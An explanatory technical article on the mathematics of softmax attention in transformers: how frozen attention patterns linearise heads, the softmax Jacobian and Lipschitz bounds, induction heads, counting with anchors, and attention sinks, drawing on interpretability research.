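# Softmax attention patterns and the practice of freezing them to linearize transformers

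## Attention heads, the residual stream and the terms used here

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, each head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each token so far. It gets these weights from softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one.

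Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks. Researchers in this field often freeze the attention pattern, which means they record a head's attention weights on one prompt and keep them at those values while varying everything else. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) recommended this as a way to think about small transformers, because the rest of an attention layer is linear once the weights are constant. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described the drawback that an analysis with frozen weights ignores why the head attended where it did.

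### From token to logits

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and follow its last token, supposing that every word and the full stop make one token each. The embedding, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, supplies a vector for "cat". This vector had 512 entries in the main model of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer; in large models it can have tens of thousands. (The 2017 model was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. Most language models since then are decoder-only, and read from left to right.)

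The embedding vector is the first content of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. A layer makes two additions. If $x$ stands for the stream as the layer receives it, then

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

In these equations, each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls them across layers, which shows that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. To delete something from the stream, a later component has to add its negative.

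The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It does this separately at every position, so "sat", six positions back, can influence what happens at the second "cat" only through attention.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the final vector to produce one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax over the logits gives the model's probabilities for the next token. Interpretability researchers often measure effects on logits rather than probabilities because, apart from a normalization step, a logit is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries.

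### Inside one attention head

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each working with vectors of 64 entries. A head has three matrices that turn the residual stream into queries, keys and values:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

Here $i$ is the query position, the token that receives information, and $j$ is a key position, a token that may supply it. The attention score is the scaled dot product of the two:

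$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The square root keeps scores at a moderate size. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$; at length 64 it would typically be about 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step large dot products would push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

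A causal mask then sets the score to $-\infty$ for every position after $i$, so that no token can draw on text that comes later. The softmax makes the remaining scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

These weights are the attention pattern. For each query position they are non-negative and sum to one, and since the denominator contains every score, a change in one score moves every weight in the row. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the width of the stream:

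$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

"Attention Is All You Need" concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding the outputs, which lets us study each head separately.

Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each token's embedding, so position was in the residual stream from the start. Many later models introduce position only when they compute queries and keys. The common rotary method changes the query and key transformations according to position, so a score can depend on information that is not in the residual stream.

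The model contains three kinds of nonlinear function: the softmax in the heads, the MLP's activation function, and normalization. The activation function in the original model was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Normalization rescales the stream vector to a standard size, in most current designs just before a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues found that layer normalization poses little problem for linear analysis, because subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned weights are both linear. Only the division by the vector's spread is nonlinear. For a given prompt, the divisor is one number per position, which an analyst can record and hold constant, like an attention pattern.

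A head also multiplies queries by keys to compute its scores, and weights by values to compute its output. All four depend on the residual stream, so a head would be nonlinear even without its softmax.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, so substituting their definitions eliminates them from the formula and gives $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This is the QK circuit, the part of a head that computes the scores and so determines where the head attends. A score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the residual stream at either the query or the key position when the stream at the other is held fixed.

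The value and output matrices merge in the same way into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the head's output becomes $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and how that information is written to the output. The query token affects the output only through the attention weights $A_{ij}$. Elhage and colleagues found that this leads to a kind of error in one-layer models. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The two circuits have separate weights and can be studied separately, but both take their input from the same vectors $x_j$.

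### Induction heads

On a text of the form [A][B] … [A], an induction head raises the probability that [B] comes next, whatever A and B are. For example, it raises the logit of "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The stream at "sat" then contains the information that "cat" precedes it. In the induction head, the query from the second "cat" matches the key computed from this information, so "sat" gets a high attention score, and the OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the first enters the second through its keys. When the current token had not appeared earlier in the context, the induction heads in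 their small models attended to the first token and had no effect.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. Larger models also have looser versions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes induction heads in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that often copy literally, and others in the middle layers that match on something more abstract than the token. One of these middle-layer heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit alone matches the "ee" sound, and the OV circuit then copies the line break as it would in a literal induction head.

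### Features and interventions

Single entries of a residual stream vector rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, found by a trained dictionary, that tends to stand for one recognisable property, such as "the last token was *Aunt*". The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A transcoder is a sparse, more readable substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce that layer's output from its input. However, Barez and colleagues note that when researchers train the same autoencoder from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

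Researchers intervene on an activation to find out what it causes. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average.

Ablation can test whether a model relies on particular heads, such as induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the output of all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

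*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations of the previous-token heads, which come one step earlier in the circuit. In Pythia 1B, an open model, removing eight of these heads cut accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set gave 4.40%. The two-head account predicts this drop, though the starting accuracy was low. The evidence from a second model, OLMoE, is weaker because random removals also lowered accuracy substantially, from 4.80% to 1.30%, compared with 0.30% when the previous-token heads were removed.

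### A three-token example

A very small case is enough to do the arithmetic by hand. A head attends from one query position to three source tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Let each value be a single number, the amount that the token would add to one particular logit if it had all the head's weight: 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. (In a real model one would get this number by passing the token's stream vector through $W_{OV}$ and then through that logit's row of the unembedding, leaving aside normalization and any later layers.)

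| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.575 |

The attention pattern is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the head raises the logit by 0.575. Token B contributes nothing to that increase, although it receives about a quarter of the attention weight.

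Suppose the residual stream changes at C. This may change C's value, its key, or both, and a changed key alters all three weights. The value effect is the part of the resulting change in the head's output that comes through the values while the weights stay fixed. The pattern effect is the part that comes from changed weights. A frozen pattern keeps the weights from one forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt), so only the value effect remains. The model calculates a recomputed pattern from the changed queries and keys, so both effects can occur.

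A head's output is its attention pattern times its values, and both come from the same residual stream. Freezing the pattern lets an analyst trace what the head copies, but not why it attends where it does. This loss is large for an induction head, because the previous-token head acts on it through the keys. Freezing the induction head's pattern removes that influence entirely, although the copying of "sat" remains easy to trace.

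## How softmax makes every attention weight depend on every score

A frozen pattern leaves out every change in the attention weights. The size of those changes depends on the softmax, which couples all the weights for a given query position. Each query position has its own softmax, so we can drop the index $i$ for now. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$, $a_j$ its weight and $v_j$ its value, measured at the same place as the head's output $o$, so that $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ as in the three-token example.

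### Exponentiate, sum, divide

The softmax exponentiates each score, sums the results and divides each of them by the total, which is 11.107 for the example's scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponential of a score depends on that score alone, so tokens affect each other's weights only through this total. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) separates the two parts by taking logarithms:

$$\log a_j = s_j - \log \sum_m e^{s_m}.$$

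The second term, 2.408 in the example, is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens. The ratio of their weights is $a_j / a_k = e^{s_j - s_k}$. A has 2.718 times the weight of B because its score is higher by 1, and adding a hundred more tokens to the context would not change that ratio.

Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, since every exponential and the total grow by the same factor. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same pattern as 2, 1 and 0. No other change to the scores has this property, as *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) notes in its list of softmax properties. One consequence is that a constant vector $b$ added to every key has no effect on the pattern, because it raises all the scores of a query $q$ by the same $q \cdot b / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. (Rotary position encoding breaks this exact cancellation if the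 model adds $b$ before rotating the keys.)

Why use an exponential at all? Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, recast a classic result from statistical mechanics as an answer. Among all non-negative weights $p_j$ that sum to one, the attention weights are the only ones that maximize

$$\sum_j p_j s_j - \sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The first sum is the average score, weighted by attention, which is highest when all the weight is on the top-scoring token. The second part is the entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. The softmax weights maximize the sum of the two, and the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ inside the scores sets how much the entropy counts relative to the average score.

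### When one score changes

Suppose the score of token $j$ rises by $d$ and the others stay where they are. As a share of the old total, token $j$ had $a_j$ and now has $a_j e^d$, while the other tokens still have $1 - a_j$ between them. The new total is therefore $1 + a_j(e^d - 1)$, and dividing by it gives the new weights:

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j e^d}{1 + a_j(e^d - 1)}, \qquad a_k' = \frac{a_k}{1 + a_j(e^d - 1)} \quad \text{for } k \neq j.$$

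All the other weights shrink by the same factor, so they keep their proportions. If B's score rises from 1 to 2 in the example, the denominator is 1.421. B's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.468, A's falls from 0.665 to 0.468 (A and B now have equal scores), and C's falls from 0.090 to 0.063.

The output follows a simple rule too. Putting the new weights into $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ gives

$$o' - o = f\,(v_j - o), \qquad f = \frac{a_j(e^d - 1)}{1 + a_j(e^d - 1)}.$$

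As a token's score rises, the output moves in a straight line towards that token's value, covering a fraction $f$ of the distance. For B, $f$ is 0.296, so the output drops from 0.575 to 0.405. B contributes zero before and after, but the output drops because B takes weight from A, which was raising the logit. Removing B from the softmax by setting its score to $-\infty$ would raise the output to 0.762.

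Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, rewrite the formula for $a_j'$ to show that the log-odds of the weight, $\log \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}$, rise by exactly $d$. With the other scores fixed, a weight is therefore a sigmoid of its own score, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The other scores determine where the curve climbs. A token gets half the weight when the exponential of its score equals the sum of the exponentials of all the others. If the other tokens all score 0, this takes a score of 0 against one of them and about 6.9 against 999. Kramár and colleagues used this relation to calculate how a head's weights would change if they patched each key in turn. The number of steps grows with the square of the text length, whereas recomputing the softmax separately for each key would make it grow with the cube.

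A changed key alters only one score at each query position, so these formulas apply to it directly. A changed query can alter all the scores in its row at once. If score $j$ changes by $d_j$, the new weights are

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j e^{d_j}}{\sum_m a_m e^{d_m}}.$$

### Derivatives of the weights and the output

For a very small $d$, the formulas for one changed score turn into rates of change. The weight $a_j$ rises at the rate $a_j(1 - a_j)$, and every other weight $a_k$ falls at the rate $a_j a_k$. The Jacobian is the matrix that collects these rates, with a row for each weight and a column for each score:

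$$J = \operatorname{diag}(a) - a a^\top,$$

where $\operatorname{diag}(a)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the three-token example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.223 & -0.163 & -0.060 \\ -0.163 & 0.185 & -0.022 \\ -0.060 & -0.022 & 0.082 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because the weights always sum to one, and each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The matrix is also symmetric, so raising token A's score lowers token B's weight at the same rate as raising B's score lowers A's weight.

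To get the derivative of the output, multiply each weight's rate of change by that token's value and add up:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_k a_k v_k = a_j (v_j - o).$$

| Token | Weight $a_j$ | Value $v_j$ | $v_j - o$ | Derivative $a_j(v_j - o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 1 | 0.425 | +0.283 |
| B | 0.245 | 0 | −0.575 | −0.141 |
| C | 0.090 | −1 | −1.575 | −0.142 |

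The effect of raising a token's score depends on the token's weight and on how far its value is from the current output. B has a value of zero, yet raising its score lowers the output almost exactly as fast as raising C's, because B's larger weight makes up for its smaller distance from the output. A token whose value equaled the current output of 0.575 could gain or lose any amount of weight without changing the output. The derivatives are only accurate for small changes. For a rise of 1 in B's score, the derivative gives a drop of 0.141, but the actual drop is 0.170 because the output becomes more sensitive to B's score as B gains weight.

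The same comparison with the average determines how a head's scores change during training. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, showed that the gradient of the training loss with respect to token $j$'s score is $a_j(b_j - \sum_k a_k b_k)$, where $b_j$ is the dot product of the token's value with the gradient arriving at the head's output. Training therefore raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss by more than the attention-weighted average value does, and lowers the rest. Litman points out that an identical rule in reinforcement learning compares an action's reward with the average reward.

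### How sensitive the weights can be

A weight $a$ responds to its own score at the rate $a(1 - a)$, which peaks at 1/4 when $a = 1/2$ and falls to 0.0099 when $a$ is 0.99 or 0.01. Attention is saturated when the pattern is so close to all-or-nothing that small changes in the scores hardly move it. Gradient-based attribution can fail there because the derivatives are near zero even though a large change in a score may still matter. For example, a weight of 0.001 becomes 0.957 if its score rises by 10.

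The figure of 1/4 applies to one weight and one score. When all the scores can change together, the relevant measure is the Jacobian's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Row $j$ of the Jacobian has $a_j(1 - a_j)$ on the diagonal and negative entries elsewhere that sum to $-a_j(1 - a_j)$, so its absolute values sum to $2a_j(1 - a_j)$, which is at most 1/2. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm cannot exceed its largest absolute row sum, so the norm is also at most 1/2. The weight vector therefore never moves more than half as far as the score vector.

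Researchers call such a limit a Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ such that a function's output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax's constant is 1/2 for all the $\ell_p$ norms, a family of ways to measure a vector's length that includes ordinary Euclidean length. No smaller constant works, because the ratio of output change to input change approaches 1/2 when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally and one of their scores rises while the other falls.

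*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same bound from a variance. For a vector $u$ of length 1, $u^\top J u$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ when we draw entry $j$ with probability $a_j$. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so this variance is at most $2/4 = 1/2$.

Papers have given different values for this number. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proved a looser bound of 1, which many later papers adopted. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) already gave 1/2, but papers kept using the bound of 1. Nair also cites a paper that gives 1/4, which is correct for a single diagonal entry of the Jacobian but too low for the whole matrix.

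Nair also perturbed the attention scores of two language models and measured how far the weights moved relative to the scores. The highest ratios were 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over all heads, layers and tokens, so both models come close to the limit somewhere, but a typical attention pattern may be much less sensitive.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper bound that takes the pattern into account. The spectral norm is at most $a_{(1)}(1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)})$, where $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. In the three-token example, the true norm is 0.371, the new bound is 0.386 and the row-sum bound is 0.445. In a large vision transformer, the new bound exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, and the row-sum bound exceeded it by 85%. The new bound is small both when one token has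 nearly all the weight and when every token has very little.

### The sensitivity of a whole head

The softmax limits how fast the attention weights can change with the scores, but the head's output can change much faster with the residual stream, because a small change in the residual stream can produce a very large change in the scores. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their simplest case has a single number at each position. If the number at the query position is zero, all the scores are zero and the head takes a plain average of its inputs. Moving the query slightly away from zero changes each score in proportion to the number at that key position. The output then changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs,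 which has no upper limit.

Normalization keeps the inputs of real transformers within bounds, so the sensitivity is finite in practice. Its maximum depends on the sizes of the vectors. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) derives a bound for its version of attention that equals 1 if all queries, keys and values have a norm of 1 and can grow if their norms are larger.

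The full derivative of a head has one part for the values and another for the pattern. With the indices restored, the output at position $i$ responds to the residual stream at an earlier position $j$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij} W_{OV} + \frac{A_{ij}\,(W_{OV} x_j - o_i)\, x_i^\top W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The first term is the value effect of a small change, and the second is the pattern effect. In the second term, $x_i^\top W_{QK} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ converts the change in the stream into a change in the score, and $A_{ij}(W_{OV} x_j - o_i)$ is the derivative $a_j(v_j - o)$ from above. Freezing the pattern keeps only the first term. In Yudin and colleagues' bound for the whole head, the pattern's contribution is proportional to the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian across query positions. It also grows with the square of the input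 size, so large activations can outweigh low softmax sensitivity.

### The score, the softmax and the product with the values

An attention head has two sources of nonlinearity besides the softmax. The score is bilinear, so if we ignore normalization, it quadruples when the residual stream doubles at every position. The head also multiplies the attention weights by the values.

The three-token example shows how much this product can matter. Suppose a change in the residual stream at C raises C's value from −1 to 0 and its score from 0 to 1. The new value alone would raise the output by 0.090, and the new score alone would lower it by 0.211. These separate effects add up to −0.121, but making both changes at once raises the output by 0.001. The difference of 0.122 is the change in C's weight multiplied by the change in its value.

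Some models do without the softmax and use an alternative called linear attention, whose name refers to its computing cost, which grows linearly with the length of the text. In the simplest version the raw scores serve as weights:

$$o_i = \sum_j \left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right) W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Each term contains $x_i$ once and $x_j$ twice, so the output is a cubic function of the residual stream, and doubling the stream multiplies the output by eight. In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) note that the degree triples with each additional layer. Three such layers without residual connections compute a polynomial of degree 27.

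No term in the cubic function combines two different source tokens, so what one source token contributes never depends on another source token. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) writes out the polynomial and counts its terms. With $t$ tokens and a wide residual stream, only about $3/t$ of all possible cubic terms can appear anywhere in the output, or 0.3% for a text of 1,000 tokens.

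If the example head used the raw scores 2, 1 and 0 as weights, its output would be 2, and raising B's score would not change it. If the head took exponentials of the scores but skipped the division, its output would be 6.389, and B's score would still have no effect. The derivative of −0.141 for B's score therefore comes entirely from the shared denominator.

The exponential also adds higher powers of the score. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) expands it as a series, $e^s = 1 + s + s^2/2 + \dots$, and identifies linear attention with the term $s$. A score has degree two in the residual stream and the value has degree one, so once multiplied by the value, the successive terms have degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on. Many forms of linear attention first pass the queries and keys through a more elaborate function to approximate softmax more closely. *HLA* (2026) observes that, whatever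 the function, the result is still a single inner product between a transformed query and a transformed key.

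## What heads compute by normalising their weights to one

Softmax divides by a shared sum, which lets a head compare tokens and average over them. It also prevents the head from giving every token a low weight, which is a drawback when the head has nothing to add to the output.

### Picking the largest score

A head can find the largest of several numbers if its scores rise with the numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on this task and worked out how the models did it. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right.

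The QK circuit in these models gives each number a score that hardly depends on the query token or on position. The score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets 3.44 times the weight of the number one below it. The OV circuit copies whatever number the head attends to. For the list 50, 49, 20, 3, the weights are about 0.77 for 50, 0.23 for 49 and close to zero for the other two. The hardest kind of list has one 50 and three copies of 49. There, 50 gets 0.53 of the weight and the three copies get 0.47 combined, so 50 still outweighs them, but only because 3.44 is greater than 3. A longer list would need a larger gap between scores.

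Gross and colleagues used this account to write computer-assisted proofs of the models' accuracy. A proof that relied mainly on splitting the model into its circuits guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. A shorter proof that used more of the account guaranteed only 70.2%, because it had to assume the worst case for everything the account doesn't explain.

The head compares the numbers entirely in its attention pattern, so if we freeze the pattern for 50, 49, 20, 3 and then change the 3 to a 60, the head still mostly copies 50.

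### Averaging and counting

When all the scores are equal, a head takes a plain average of the tokens' values. If the letter "a" has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the output is the proportion of a's in the text, which doesn't determine how many there are. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a transformer with neither positional information nor a causal mask represents the sequences "10" and "1100" identically.

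Although its weights sum to one, a head can still represent the number of matching tokens by using an anchor, a token that is always present exactly once. Suppose the anchor and $m$ matching tokens have equal scores and the head ignores everything else. The anchor's weight is then $1/(1+m)$, which is 0.25 for three matches and 0.20 for four. One more match lowers it by $1/((m+1)(m+2))$, or roughly $1/m^2$ for large $m$. Going from 3 matches to 4 therefore lowers the weight by 0.05, while going from 99 to 100 lowers it by only about 0.0001.

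Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found an anchor of this kind in trained models. Their one-layer models took ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 and output how often each one occurred. With a beginning-of-sequence token as the anchor, a softmax model reached 99.9% accuracy with only two hidden neurons in its MLP. The weight on the anchor tracked the count, and the MLP's output changed when Behrens and colleagues varied the anchor's contribution. The model had learned the reverse of the scheme above, giving matching tokens low weights and other tokens high ones. The anchor's weight therefore rose with the count, which worked because every sequence had the same length. Without an anchor, softmax models came close to full accuracy only when both the embedding and the MLP's hidden layer were larger than the alphabet. Any component that all tokens share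 enters the average with a weight of exactly one, whatever the count.

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use the query token itself as the anchor. It attends equally to all $c$ copies of itself, and a positional marker makes its own share, $1/c$, readable in the output. The MLP then has to convert $1/c$ to $c$, and they prove that its width must grow in proportion to the text length to do this precisely enough. A head can instead average the embeddings of all tokens, which records every token's frequency. These frequencies can be told apart only if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and in language models it usually has far fewer.

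The shrinking steps become nearly equal if the anchor outweighs each matching token by a large factor $\gamma$. With $m$ matches, the anchor's weight is then $\gamma/(\gamma+m)$, and if $\gamma = 10{,}000$, each extra match up to 100 lowers it by about 0.0001. The rest of the model must multiply that difference by 10,000 to get a difference of one. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) proved that $\gamma$ must grow with the square of the maximum length in a one-layer model that outputs the count as a single number and has no layer normalization. Linear attention without a denominator avoids the problem because every match adds the same amount. A model with a separate output for each possible count also avoids it, although in their constructions the gap between the highest output and the others shrinks as the maximum length grows. Language models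 choose among output tokens in a similar way, so the result doesn't rule out counting in them.

Yehudai and colleagues also asked four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to count without writing out any steps. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse on longer lists. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini did far better, but their errors also grew with length. Yehudai and colleagues attribute this growth to the architecture. All four models use softmax attention, so it can't explain the large differences between them, which Yehudai and colleagues attribute to training data.

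More recent work suggests that models often represent the count internally. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, recovered counts from intermediate layers with linear probes that explained over 99% of the variance, though such probes may still be off by one on a long list. The directions that encoded the count were nearly orthogonal to those that raise the logits of digits, so the model made little use of the count when it answered. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that open-weight models build up the count across the positions of the listed items. Transplanting the residual stream at the last eight to twelve items from another sequence made gpt-oss-20b continue from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Because this count is spread over many positions and layers rather than held in a single weight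 of $1/(1+m)$, the limits of one softmax do not carry over directly to a whole model.

### Attention sinks

A head's weights sum to one even when no token is worth attending to. Lowering all the scores does not help, because the softmax ignores a shift that they all share. But a head can write almost nothing if it puts its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. Let $a_0$ and $v_0$ be that token's weight and value, and let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of the other values, with their weights scaled up to sum to one. Then

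$$o = a_0 v_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\bar v.$$

If $v_0$ is zero, including this token scales the head's output by $1 - a_0$. At $a_0 = 0.95$, the output is a twentieth of what it would be without the token.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023, while trying to run language models on very long texts by keeping only recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that their models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping four of them brought it back down. The softmax formula suggests a reason. If a token with 95% of the weight is removed, all the other weights grow twentyfold, and a head that was adding almost nothing to the output starts to contribute at full strength.

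Sinks are very common. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. The Llama figure was still 91% when the input was random tokens. In that model, the first token's values were much smaller than those of other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads passed it in the 8B model and 78% in the 405B model.

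*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a reason the sink forms on the first token. Every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. But a token does not have to be first to become the sink. When Gu and colleagues always put the same token in second or third place during training, the sink moved to that token.

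### Rival explanations

Attention sinks are usually explained as a way for heads to do nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

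*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task of this kind. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it left substantial weight on ordinary tokens at positions without a trigger, their values would have to be almost zero for the output to vanish, but the model needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. At those positions, nearly all the weight must therefore go to the first token, which has no content in this task. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Attention that replaces the softmax with a ReLU on each score solves the task without a sink.

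Barbero and colleagues emphasise a different benefit of sinks. Attention mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model with a long text, repeated mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar. Sinks slow this down. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. However, in a small model that always saw this token during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the extra spreading may partly reflect a model that no longer works properly. A second experiment avoids this problem. Models with about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer texts. The theory behind these experiments gives a bound on how far a change can spread, but it does not differentiate through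 the softmax, so it is also a frozen-pattern analysis. The two explanations of sinks are compatible, because an idle head does not mix tokens.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks serve to rescale what the other tokens contribute. The scaling factor in the formula above is $1 - a_0$, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The head doing nothing is the extreme case, where the factor approaches 0.

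*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) focuses on how sinks arise. A few early MLP layers produce very large activations at certain tokens. Normalization then turns all these tokens into nearly the same vector, so their keys barely change from prompt to prompt. A head has a sink when its queries align with these keys.

The sum-to-one rule may not be the only cause of sinks. Ran-Milo cites Mamba models, which have no softmax attention, as free of sinks, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computed a matrix for Falcon-Mamba-7B that is analogous to an attention pattern, and the first token dominated it in the final layers. However, an entry in this matrix is not quite the same as an attention weight.

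### Attention without the sum-to-one rule

Gu and colleagues tested the role of normalization directly by changing the attention in small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, not normalized | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
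| Softmax with an extra key of value zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

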